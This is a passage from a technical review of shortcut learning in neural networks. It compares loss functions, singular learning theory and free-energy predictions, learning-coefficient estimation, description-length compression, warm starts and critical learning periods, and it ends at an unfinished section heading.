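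Lim and colleagues also prove that a very strong logit penalty gives the same decision boundary as squared error. A strong penalty keeps the logits close to zero, where cross-entropy is nearly a straight line with slope $-\tfrac12$ in the margin. Adding the penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}f(x)^2$ to this line gives, up to a constant, a squared error with a target margin of $1/(2\mu)$. A classifier whose margin is controlled this strongly therefore still has whatever bias squared error has.

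This is consistent with the theorem on equal margins. In Puli and colleagues' task, the core feature is the noise-free label, so it can give every example the same margin, and minimising squared error also leads to that solution. In the clustered data, the core feature is noisy and no linear model equalises the margins. Photographs are probably more like the clustered data, because birds of one species differ in pose, size and lighting.

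The experiments support this only modestly. Lim and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour agreed with the label 95% of the time. On test digits with random colours, it scored about 92% with cross-entropy, squared error or the logit penalty, compared with more than 98% for a network trained on ordinary MNIST, so the shortcut did some harm under all three losses. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they compared the network's answers with the true labels and with shortcut labels derived from the network's own mistakes. Under every loss, the answers matched the shortcut labels more often than the true labels, at about 83% against 82% on Waterbirds and 95.3% against 95.1% on CelebA. These gaps are tiny, and the logit penalty had a fixed strength of 0.1, whereas Puli and colleagues tuned theirs for each class.

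### Whether cross-entropy is essential

Squared error, $\tfrac12(1-m)^2$, pulls each margin towards 1 from both sides. The *hinge loss*, $\max(0, 1-m)$, is nonzero for an example only while the model misclassifies it or classifies it correctly with a margin below 1, as *An analytic theory of shallow networks dynamics for hinge loss classification* (2020) explains. The table compares the losses on the linear model with colour at strength 3 and shape at strength 1, starting from zero.

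| Loss | Pull on an example with margin m | Colour always right | Colour wrong on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1/(1+eᵐ), never zero | Colour supplies 90% of the margin | Colour's contribution settles at 1.47 while shape's keeps growing |
| Squared error | 1 − m, reverses above 1 | Colour supplies 90% of the margin | Colour's contribution is below 0.001 by t = 40 |
| Hinge | 1 below margin 1, then zero | Colour supplies 90% of the margin | Colour's contribution reaches zero at about t = 10 |

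When the two features always agree, the hinge loss gives the same shares as the other two losses. It also limits shape the most, because the gradient becomes exactly zero once colour has raised the margin to 1, and shape's contribution then stops at 0.1. In the two-layer version with starting weights of 0.001, the shape weight stops permanently at 0.007.

The choice of loss matters when some examples contradict the shortcut. Under cross-entropy, using colour to raise margins that are already large keeps lowering the loss, while under the other two losses it stops helping, and the contradicting examples remove the classifier's reliance on colour. This supports part of the case against large margins. *Gradient Starvation* warns that results for squared error do not readily carry over to cross-entropy. Here, the result for how long the shortcut lasts does not carry over, but the result for how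 two agreeing features share the margin does.

*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) compared cross-entropy and squared error in a network with two hidden layers, trained to tell cars from trucks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The researchers tracked small groups of images, including mislabelled ones and correctly labelled ones whose pixel values they had pushed far from the other class. They trained at the *edge of stability*, where the loss curves as sharply as it can without making training diverge at the chosen step size. To see which images this regime helps, they halved the learning rate in a copy of each run, which temporarily took the copy out of the regime.

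With squared error, staying at the edge of stability sped up learning on both the mislabelled images and the extreme but correctly labelled ones. With cross-entropy on the same data, the network became confident on the extreme images and their gradients shrank. The extreme images' influence on the most sharply curved direction fell by orders of magnitude, and staying at the edge sped up learning only on the mislabelled images.

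The mislabelled images resemble examples that contradict a shortcut, since the network's usual rule gives the wrong answer on them and their gradients persist. This supports the mechanism behind delay, in which the cross-entropy gradient shrinks on examples the network already gets right. We can infer little from it about under-weighting, because the groups contain different images rather than competing features of the same image. Kwag and colleagues also point out that squared-error gradients vanish on perfectly fitted examples. In their runs, the network had not yet fitted the extreme images that closely, so the contrast between the two losses may depend on when training stops.

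Losses other than cross-entropy can also lead to the max-margin classifier. Nacson and colleagues proved this for a large family of losses whose tails fall quickly enough, in linear networks of any depth. They also showed that the result fails for heavier tails, such as those that fall like a power of the margin. Puli and colleagues leave open whether losses with these heavier tails also favour shortcuts.

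## The Bayesian view: simple solutions hold more of the posterior

The explanations so far are all based on gradient descent, either its individual steps or the classifier it ends at. The Bayesian explanation, which doesn't involve gradient descent, is that networks rely on a shortcut feature because far more of the parameter settings that fit the training data use the shortcut than use the core feature.

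The posterior can reproduce one of the earlier results without any training. The example is the linear model with colour at strength 3 and shape at strength 1, where both features always predict the correct label and the two weights have the same Gaussian prior centred on zero. The labels provide information only about the margin, $3w_c + w_s$, so the relative probability of weight pairs with the same margin depends only on the prior. On average these pairs point in the direction $(3, 1)$, so colour supplies nine tenths of the margin, as it did after gradient descent from zero.

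In that example, the prior alone determines which solution holds more of the posterior. Networks with several layers add another effect, because some solutions have many more nearby parameter settings that behave almost the same way than others do.

### A flat valley and a sharp pit

For example, a space with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, might contain two square regions of side 2. Each region has the same uniform prior and a perfect solution at its centre, from which $a$ and $b$ are measured. In the first region, a pit, the average loss is $a^2 + b^2$, so any move away from the centre raises it. In the second, a valley, the average loss is $a^2$, so changing $b$ has no effect.

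With $n$ training examples, the posterior weights each setting by $e^{-n \times \text{loss}}$. Adding up these weights over each square gives approximately

$$\text{pit: } \frac{\pi}{n}, \qquad \text{valley: } 2\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}}.$$

With 100 examples, the valley therefore holds 11 times as much of the posterior as the pit, and with 10,000 it holds 113 times as much. The ratio grows because more data rules out settings that fit slightly worse, which shrinks the remaining region in two directions in the pit but in only one in the valley.

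Steepness matters less than the number of flat directions. At any given large $n$, a pit with a hundredth of the curvature would hold a hundred times as much of the posterior, but the valley would still hold more of it than the pit beyond about 7,900 examples.

Neural networks have many flat directions. A common source, described in Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), is a hidden unit whose output weights are zero, because its incoming weights can then change without affecting the network's output. A solution that needs few hidden units leaves the parameters of the others almost unconstrained. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's task, XOR needs four hidden units and the shortcut needs only one input. In a large network, a shortcut solution would therefore probably leave more parameters free than an XOR solution.

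### The free energy formula

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* turns this picture into a general formula. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of all the settings in a region whose expected loss is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best one there. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the share of contradicting examples.) As the tolerance shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{M-1}.$$

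The exponent $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*, and the whole number $M$ is its *multiplicity*, which has a much smaller effect. In the pit, the settings within the tolerance form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. In the valley, they form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. A smaller $\lambda$ means near-optimal settings are more plentiful. Equivalently, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) describes $\lambda$ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a suitable setting when an already small tolerance is halved.

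If each of a model's $d$ parameters affects the predictions independently, $\lambda = d/2$, so $2\lambda$ works as an effective number of parameters. For example, a linear hidden unit with ten incoming weights and one output weight has eleven parameters. When the network uses the unit, those parameters can change its function in only ten independent ways, because doubling the incoming weights and halving the output weight has no effect. The unit then adds 5 to $\lambda$. When the best function doesn't need the unit, the unit adds only $\tfrac12$.

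The step from volume to posterior is short. A setting whose loss exceeds the best by $\varepsilon$ has its weight reduced by the factor $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, so only settings within about $1/n$ of the best keep much weight. Their volume is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus the logarithm of that is $\lambda \log n$. Adding the total loss of the best setting gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy:

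$$F_n = nL_n + \lambda \log n - (M-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent training examples and $L_n$ is the average training loss of the best solution in the region. The last term stays bounded as $n$ grows and depends partly on the prior density near the solution and how steeply the loss rises around it. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to $e^{-F_n}$. Most applications keep only the first two terms, $nL_n + \lambda\log n$. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) cautions that the smaller terms may also matter, especially when the competing solutions are computer programs.

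The theorem assumes a bounded parameter space, a smooth loss and a solution that reaches the minimum, and the earlier examples do not all meet these conditions. Cross-entropy has no minimum on separable data, so the formula applies only if something limits the weights or the labels contain noise. ReLU networks also may not be smooth enough.

The formula also cannot explain a preference between optimal solutions in the linearised networks for which Pezeshki and colleagues proved starvation. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) proves that $\lambda$ in such a network is half the number of independent directions that affect its predictions. That number is the same for every optimal solution, so $\lambda$ cannot favour one over another. The prior can still favour one, as it did for colour and shape, but a preference for small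 $\lambda$ requires a network that learns its own features.

### When the posterior changes sides

Suppose a shortcut solution has an average loss of 0.05 and $\lambda = 5$, while a core solution has a loss of 0.01 and $\lambda = 20$. A loss of 0.05 is about the best a classifier can do with a shortcut that is wrong on 0.9% of the examples. The two free energies are

$$F_{\text{short}} = 0.05\,n + 5\log n, \qquad F_{\text{core}} = 0.01\,n + 20\log n.$$

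| Training examples | Shortcut free energy | Core free energy | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84.5 | 148.2 | Over 10²⁷ to 1 for the shortcut |
| 2,900 | 184.9 | 188.4 | 36 to 1 for the shortcut |
| 3,000 | 190.0 | 190.1 | About even |
| 3,100 | 195.2 | 191.8 | 30 to 1 for the core feature |
| 10,000 | 546.1 | 284.2 | Over 10¹¹³ to 1 for the core feature |

With few examples, the posterior favors the shortcut because it has many more near-equivalent settings. Each new example adds 0.04 to the core solution's advantage in fit, while its disadvantage in complexity grows only with the logarithm of $n$. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, the posterior moves to the more complex solution once $\log(n)/n$ falls below the gap in loss divided by the gap in $\lambda$. Here that ratio is $0.04/15$, so the move happens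 at $n \approx 3{,}000$, when the training set contains about 26 examples that contradict the shortcut.

The neglected terms change this result only slightly. If the prior made the region around the core solution a thousand times less likely, the core solution would begin to hold more of the posterior at about 3,200 examples.

If both solutions have the same loss, the posterior keeps favouring the shortcut as examples are added. The odds in its favour are roughly $n^{15}$ to 1, or $10^{30}$ with 100 examples and $10^{45}$ with 1,000. *Patterning* (2026) uses Watanabe's term *internal model selection* for this preference among equally good solutions. The preference would explain why Teney and colleagues' networks used only the digit in their four-block images, though starvation explains that too. The neglected terms matter more when the losses are equal, because no growing gap in loss outweighs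 them. If the solutions differed in $\lambda$ by only one half, it would take a million examples for the simpler one to overcome a thousandfold disadvantage in the prior.

The favoured solution may still fail on new kinds of data. Watanabe also proved that when the model can represent the true distribution, the expected error of Bayesian prediction, measured as the excess loss over that distribution, is about $\lambda/n$, but this result only covers new data from the same source as the training set. As Levine points out, we can't tell from the theory whether the favoured solution does what people intended or follows a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

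### A formula without training steps

The formula does not include gradients, step size, the number of training steps or the order of learning. Ten passes through 1,000 images still give $n = 1{,}000$. If networks behaved like the posterior, longer training on the same images would not stop them relying on the shortcut, but new images could. Under gradient starvation, longer training can also help, provided some of the images contradict the shortcut. Giving the core feature a head start changes the course of gradient descent but not the posterior.

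The theorem concerns Bayesian learning, and its link to ordinary training is much less certain. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and its relation to stochastic gradient descent as conjectural. One reason to expect a connection is that gradient descent on random batches is noisy, and noisy descent can resemble sampling from a posterior.

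Cullen and colleagues looked for signs of such a connection in *grokking*, where a network first memorises its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. They trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of all possible pairs. Training accuracy quickly reached its maximum, but accuracy on the remaining pairs rose sharply only long afterwards, while the estimated $\lambda$ passed its peak and fell, on average over 100 random starts. They computed those estimates from the training data alone.

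This fits a drift from a complex solution to a simpler one with the same training loss. It also shows that networks don't always reach the simplest solution first, so the solution learned early may not be the one the posterior favours. The free energy could at most predict where such a network ends up. Cullen and colleagues treat the timing as a separate question about the optimiser. These runs also used weight decay, which may have driven part of the change.

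The ranking of the two solutions depends on the estimates, because the paper's exact formulas don't establish it. For a network of this size, with 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give a $\lambda$ of at most about 27,000 for memorisation and about 81,000 for a typical solution that has learned the rule, the reverse of the estimated ranking. But the two values aren't comparable, because the first formula treats the hidden weights as frozen. The second value would also be lower if the trained network effectively used only some of its units.

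### Estimating the learning coefficient

Computing $\lambda$ exactly requires resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that is practical only for small or specially structured models. For other networks, researchers estimate $\lambda$ by measuring how much the loss rises when they perturb the trained weights.

They first flatten the posterior by multiplying the total loss by a factor $\beta$ below 1. Starting from the trained parameters $\theta^*$, they take gradient steps on random batches, add Gaussian noise at each step and include a weak pull back towards $\theta^*$, so that the parameters wander around the solution without leaving it. If $\overline{L}$ is the average loss along the way, the estimate is

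$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\overline{L} - L_n(\theta^*)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

This gives the right answers for the pit and the valley. Noise along a direction in which the loss is quadratic raises $n\beta L$ by one half on average, and noise along a flat direction does not raise it. The pit has two quadratic directions and the valley has one, so the estimates are 1 for the pit and $\tfrac12$ for the valley.

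The strongest evidence that the method works at scale comes from deep linear networks, which stack several layers without a nonlinearity and whose true $\lambda$ is known from theory. Furman and Lau's estimates were close to the true values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. In small ReLU networks, their estimates from random batches almost exactly matched those from a slower method that uses the full gradient. Nobody has derived $\lambda$ for deep nonlinear networks in general, so the estimates can't be checked in the same way for the networks where shortcuts matter most.

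In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built a stricter benchmark from deep linear networks, where exact values are known at several kinds of solution. All five sampling methods they tested were accurate on average at some step size. But with the most common method, many runs diverged at the same step sizes where the average was accurate. In a small language model, this method could return plausible but wrong values with no obvious warning. A variant that adapts the step size for each parameter was accurate over a wider range and failed more visibly when the steps were too large. No proof guarantees that any of these methods converges for deep linear networks, because the existing proofs require limits on how fast the gradient can grow, and these networks violate them.

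The errors also depended on the solution. The common method gave values too low at the solutions with the most flat directions, and two adaptive methods gave values too high at solutions with fewer. If this pattern holds for shortcut tasks, both errors would exaggerate the gap between a simple shortcut solution and a complex core one. In the worked example, estimating 30 instead of 20 for the core solution would move the predicted switch from 3,000 to about 5,400 examples, and estimating 10 would move it to 840.

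Researchers still choose the sampling settings largely by eye. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes plotting the loss during sampling and keeping settings that make it rise and then level off. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight sampling runs of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each run. This took only about one hour on a TPU, Google's AI chip, for each network's training history.

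That study and Cullen and colleagues both set $n\beta$ to 30, which under the theorem's choice of $\beta$ would correspond to a dataset of only about 150 examples. If the core solution in the worked example followed the formula that far from its minimum, sampling at this setting would raise its loss by $20/30 \approx 0.67$, close to the loss of 0.69 from guessing between two classes. Such an estimate describes a wide region around a solution, while the posterior at 3,000 examples depends on a much smaller one. Comparing estimates made with the same settings is safer than relying on their absolute values, and Cullen and colleagues interpret theirs only by comparison. But predicting the dataset size at which a network should abandon a shortcut requires the absolute values.

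### Predicting the switch from description length

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predicted such dataset sizes with a different measure of complexity. They treat learning as compression. Someone who wants to transmit the training labels to a person who already has the images can first send a model and then only the information that the model fails to predict. A label to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The total cost is

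$$\text{bits to describe the model} + N \times \text{average bits per label},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. The best compressor uses a cheap, inaccurate model for a small dataset and an expensive, accurate one for a large dataset.

The second term is the total cross-entropy in different units, and the first plays the role of $\lambda\log n$. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) makes the connection precise by proving that there is a two-part code of this kind whose overhead involves $\lambda$. In the worked example, the core solution's extra complexity at 3,000 examples is 173 bits, and the solution saves 0.058 bits per label. However, Marty and colleagues' first term, the description length, stays fixed as the dataset grows, whereas $\lambda \log n$ rises slowly.

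Their main task was a version of Colored MNIST in which the digit's shape always gave the right label, unlike in the original, while colour matched the label on 75% of the images. A model that uses only colour needs at least 0.81 bits per label, however much data it has, while one that uses shape can approach zero. If shape took 1,000 more bits to describe than colour, for example, the switch from colour to shape would come at about 1,230 images, or at about 2,130 if colour were right 90% of the time.

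To measure the description length of a feature, Marty and colleagues randomly shuffled all the other features in a dataset. They trained networks on larger and larger parts of it and recorded how well each one predicted the next block of images. The description length is the total loss above the level at which the learning curve settles. A feature that networks learn from a few images therefore has a shorter description than one that takes thousands. The researchers also considered partly trained networks as candidates, since a rough idea of a digit's outline takes less information to describe than full knowledge of handwriting.

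They then trained new networks on the original images, which contained all the features, at many dataset sizes. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 units. To see which feature a network used, they shuffled that feature among the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. The observed switch was the dataset size at which shuffling the digits began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the colours did.

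A second task reversed the role of the core feature, shape. Colour alone was uninformative, shape was right 85% of the time, and a column of pixels at the edge of each image held one of 100 patterns. Each pattern indicated which of two colour rules applied, so a network that memorised the patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label. The theory predicts that networks will rely on shape at moderate dataset sizes and abandon it once they have enough data to make memorising the patterns worthwhile. As predicted, reliance on shape peaked in the middle of the range and then fell as the dataset grew. With more patterns, the switch happened at a larger dataset size.

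Across all versions of both tasks, the predicted and observed switching sizes had a correlation of 0.976, and most predicted sizes were close to the observed ones. The agreement is impressive because the researchers took the description lengths from networks that learned one feature at a time, and their prediction had no term for one feature interfering with the learning of another.

The networks switched gradually, however, and used both features near the predicted size. An ideal compressor that must choose between colour and shape drops colour completely at the switching point, much as the posterior in the worked example moves from one region to the other within a few hundred examples. Marty and colleagues suggest that a hybrid model, which has partly learned shape and still makes some use of colour, may compress the data best near that point. Their calculation doesn't include such hybrids.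 A Bayesian could make the same argument by adding a third region, with a loss and a $\lambda$ between those of the other two.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether features learned early block others within a single training run, because a new network was trained from random weights on each dataset. Starvation could keep a network that first learned colour from 500 images relying on colour long after 5,000 more were added, even if a new network trained on all 5,500 would use shape. Continuing to train one network as the dataset grows, and comparing it with new networks at each size, would test this directly.

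Dataset size also affected how long the networks trained. Training stopped after three epochs without sufficient improvement. At a batch size of 64, three epochs are about 30 steps with 640 images but 3,000 steps with 64,000, so the networks with more data had many more steps to get through a period of slow progress. This additional training could explain some of the switch from colour to shape.

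The complexity measure is also a problem for the Bayesian interpretation, because it depends on how many examples a network trained by gradient descent needs to learn each feature. A feature that produces strong gradients may need fewer examples and so be assigned a short description length, even if solutions that use it occupy little of the parameter space. The starvation account also predicts that features learned quickly will dominate those learned slowly. The close match between prediction and observation is good evidence that learning speed and predictive value together determine which feature dominates on these tasks. But it doesn't show whether the quick feature dominates because it is simple in the Bayesian sense or because it reduces the gradient for the slower one.

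## Whether the result depends on the path of training

Two networks with the same prior and training data have the same posterior, whichever feature each learned first. If trapping occurs, however, the order of learning can lead them to different solutions. Experiments that change only this order should therefore help distinguish trapping from the Bayesian explanation. They can't distinguish the Bayesian explanation from all of the starvation theory, because the formal starvation theorem doesn't depend on training history either.

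### Weight decay as a prior

Suppose that every parameter has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Minus the logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

$$L(\theta) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

which is the total cross-entropy with weight decay $\kappa = 1/\sigma^2$. In a linear model, its single minimum is therefore also the most probable setting of the parameters, and the starvation theorem describes that setting too.

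In the linear model with colour and shape, weight decay of 0.01 on the average loss over 100 examples corresponds to a prior variance of 1. With this prior, the peak of the posterior under-weights shape exactly as weight decay did, even though the posterior is defined without reference to the training process.

This concerns the height of a region's posterior peak, while the preference for simple solutions in singular learning theory concerns the region's total posterior weight. The region with the highest peak may not have the most weight. In the earlier example of the pit and the valley, if the prior density is 50 times higher in the pit, the posterior peaks in the pit, but with 10,000 examples the valley still holds more than twice as much of the posterior as the pit.

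The two effects also enter the free energy through different terms. The Gaussian prior adds $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$, which does not change with the dataset size $n$, while the complexity term $\lambda\log n$ grows with $n$.

### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the posterior with stochastic gradient descent on the same small problem. The network compresses six numbers into two and reconstructs the six as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. In each example, one of the six numbers is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the other five are zero.

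The matrix $W$ gives each of the six numbers an arrow in the plane, and in good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. With a hexagon, the network represents all six numbers. With a pentagon, it represents five and always outputs zero for the sixth. In a variant of the pentagon, it always outputs the sixth number's average, 1/12.

| Solution | Loss | λ | Half the squared size of the parameters |
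|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Pentagon with constant output | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The hexagon has a larger $\lambda$ because it fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free within limits, namely the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias. Each of them adds one half. With a prior variance of 1, the two free energies are equal when

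$$0.02055\,n = 1.5\log n + 2.75,$$

which gives $n \approx 601$. Without the last term, which comes from the prior, the switch would happen at about 445 examples. The hexagon's larger parameters therefore delay it by about 150 examples.

Chen and colleagues checked this prediction by sampling from the posterior at a range of dataset sizes, with ten datasets for each size, and sorting the samples by number of corners. As predicted, the posterior switched from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples. Below 400 examples, the sorting became unreliable.

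Chen and colleagues then trained networks with stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples, where the formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon. They started 30 runs close to a four-cornered solution and another 400 from posterior samples for 100 examples. Some networks moved from four corners to five, but none moved from a pentagon to a hexagon in up to 5,000 epochs. Chen and colleagues note that this move may be possible but very unlikely at each step.

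This looks like trapping, since a better and more probable solution exists, but cross-entropy starvation can't be the cause. The network was trained with squared error, and the error on the ignored number is still large, at 0.056 of the pentagon's total loss of 0.069. The six numbers also don't compete to predict a shared label, as colour and shape do. Instead, if the sixth arrow is short and its bias is well below zero, the ReLU for the sixth output is off on every example, so the error produces no gradient for those parameters. Tachet des Combes and colleagues described the same kind of trap.

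### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Although training missed one of the posterior's switches, Chen and colleagues propose that whenever a network moves from one solution to another during training, the posterior moves between the same two solutions at some dataset size. They call this the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. If this is right, the new solution usually has to be more complex, because training normally moves to a lower loss, and the posterior would favour a solution with lower loss and no added complexity at every dataset size.

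They observed eight kinds of move, most of them between four-cornered solutions, and found likely Bayesian counterparts for six. Counterparts for the other two would occur at dataset sizes so small that the free energy formula is unreliable. A move to a solution with a lower loss, a smaller $\lambda$ and smaller parameters would count against the hypothesis.

The hypothesis doesn't imply the reverse, that every change in the posterior also occurs in training, so it is compatible with a network that keeps a shortcut forever.

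*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards. In its experiments, a network controlled a mouse on an 11 by 11 grid and earned more reward the sooner the mouse reached a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Early in training, the mouse moved up or left at random. Later it went to the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and eventually it went straight to the cheese.

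At each change, the *regret* (the gap between the agent's average reward and the best possible) fell sharply and the estimated $\lambda$ rose. The estimate of $\lambda$ averaged 28 over 25 runs in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The corner is a shortcut feature here and the cheese's position is the core feature, so the shortcut delayed learning of the core feature but did not prevent it.

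The result supports the hypothesis only weakly, because gradient descent would produce the same sequence if it learned easy behaviour first. The researchers chose these settings because they gave the largest share of runs with both transitions, and in some other settings the agent skipped the corner stage. The estimates of $\lambda$ are also hard to interpret at some plateaus because, as Levine points out, $\lambda$ is defined at a minimum of the loss, while a plateau can lie at a saddle point, where the loss still decreases in some directions.

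### More steps are not more data

The mouse collected new episodes at every training step, so training time and the amount of data grew together. The paper suggests that an agent may keep an inferior policy because that policy is simpler and has lower free energy at that amount of data.

In the polygon experiments, which used a fixed dataset, training did not follow the posterior. Some networks moved from the pentagon to its variant with a constant output when trained on 1,000 examples, although the formula predicts this change in the posterior at about $n = 1{,}600$ examples. They were ahead of the posterior on this change but behind it on the change to a hexagon. So the number of training steps can't simply stand in for $n$.

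*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) also kept the data fixed, using CIFAR-10 photographs with an added shortcut that agreed with the label 95% of the time. With weak weight decay, the size of the parameters kept growing over 200 epochs and the network continued to rely on the shortcut. With intermediate weight decay, the size peaked and then fell by up to 21.6%, and accuracy on photographs without the shortcut reached about 58%. The researchers interpret this late fall in parameter size as a move from the shortcut to real features. When the shortcut always agreed with the label, accuracy without it was 10.2%, about chance for ten classes.

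Training for longer on the same data can therefore help a network stop relying on a shortcut, provided that some examples contradict the shortcut and weight decay is strong enough. Both explanations can account for the role of weight decay. Weight decay keeps the residual weights above zero and increases the penalty for memorising the contradicting examples, but it also corresponds to a narrower prior, which changes the posterior.

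### Warm starts

A more direct test is to give two networks different histories and then train both on the same data. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained some networks on a random half of a dataset until they converged and then on all of it, and trained others on all of it from the start. Both groups fitted the training data about equally well, but their accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images differed.

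| Model | Optimiser | All data from the start | Half first, then all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network | SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| 18-layer residual network | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network | SGD | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| Three-layer network | Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression | SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression | Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The posterior is the same for both training histories, so it can't explain the gap in the deeper networks. The accuracy of logistic regression, a linear model with a convex loss, fell by less than one percentage point.

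A few epochs of training on half of the data were enough to harm the final network. Weight decay helped but did not close the gap with networks trained from scratch. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size did close it, but those networks took about as long to train as networks trained from scratch. Their final weights also had little correlation with their starting weights, which suggests that they kept little of the early training.

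Ash and Adams found a remedy that needs less computation, which is to shrink all the weights and add a little noise before training on the full dataset. Shrinking makes the network less confident without changing its answers much. For instance, in a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by 0.6 reduces a margin of 5 to 1.08, which raises the residual weight from 0.007 to 0.25.

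The gradient measurements fit this explanation. In warm-started networks, the new images produced much larger gradients than the old ones, and the remedy narrowed the gap. This resembles gradient starvation, but between examples instead of features. The data was split in half at random, so both halves contained the same features, and the experiment doesn't show whether an early feature blocked another one.

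*Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) later found that weight decay was generally enough to make small warm-started networks more accurate than networks trained from scratch. Weight decay gave no advantage in the larger VGG-16, though methods that partly reset the weights still worked there. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) suggests that warm starts are difficult because the network has to overwrite features it has already learned, whereas random starting weights are designed to be easy to overwrite.

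### Changing which feature comes first

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, controlled the order in which the features themselves were learned. *Representation biases* later summarised these experiments. The network had 32 binary inputs and two outputs, one for an easy feature, the value of a single input, and one for a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It learned both perfectly.

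Teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed the gap in prominence between the easy and hard features but didn't close it. Lampinen and colleagues then counted activity that reflected any pattern of the four inputs, not only the hard feature itself, which was whether their sum was odd. With this broader measure, the gap disappeared when the network learned the hard feature first but remained large when it learned both features together.

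The order in which the networks learned the features had a lasting effect on how they represented them, even though the networks behaved the same. But each feature had its own output and error, so learning one could not remove the error signal for the other. The experiment is therefore evidence that the path of training affects how networks represent features, but it does not show whether the path affects which feature they use to predict a shared label.

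The order of individual examples can also matter. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks on identical data in different orders. With random shuffling, the network scored only 0.30% after 5,000 epochs, whereas a consistent order led to a general solution and an adversarial order prevented learning. Under any prior, the posterior is the same for all these runs. However, the order differed throughout training, so the runs don't isolate the effect of what the network saw first.

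### Critical learning periods

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) first trained a network on CIFAR-10 images blurred to remove fine detail, then trained it for 160 more epochs on sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained only on sharp images, and its final error was up to three times as high.

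Even if the blurred images are counted as part of the data, the posterior would not depend on when they were shown. But in the experiment, a 40-epoch period of blur did the most damage around epoch 30 and had little or no effect late in training.

Some other early disturbances, such as turning the images upside down or permuting the labels, left no lasting damage. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the objects. Lost training time therefore can't fully explain the harm from blur. The network apparently learned to rely on coarse features, which then hindered the learning of fine ones.

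That fits starvation, but Achille and colleagues measured how strongly the network's output depended on the weights in each layer, not the gradient for fine detail. After a long period of training on blurred images, the output depended mostly on the top layer, and this didn't change once the images were sharp. After a short period, the middle layers became important again. The damage was also greater in deeper networks, and it appeared both with a constant learning rate and with Adam.

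Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, came closer to testing whether one feature can block another. Their residual network processed the two halves of each image in separate pathways that joined later. They first trained it with one half blurred, then for 180 epochs with both halves sharp. If the blur had lasted long enough, the units in the last layer responded only to the half that had always been sharp, even though the other half was now just as informative.

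The researchers suggest that features inhibit each other because they compete to solve the task. In support of this, networks that also had to reconstruct one source from the other were much less sensitive to early disturbances. Reconstruction still provides a training signal for both sources after the network can predict the label.

The effect also depended on the type of network. Kleinman and colleagues show that in a single-layer linear model with uncorrelated inputs, removing one source does not change how the model learns another. In a two-layer linear network, removing a source can delay how other features are learned, but the network eventually reaches the best solution. The deeper nonlinear networks did not recover in the experiments. This is the best evidence here for trapping by an early feature, but after 180 epochs, trapping would look the same as an extremely long delay. The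 delay in the two-layer model of colour and shape was also practically permanent.

### Removing a shortcut late

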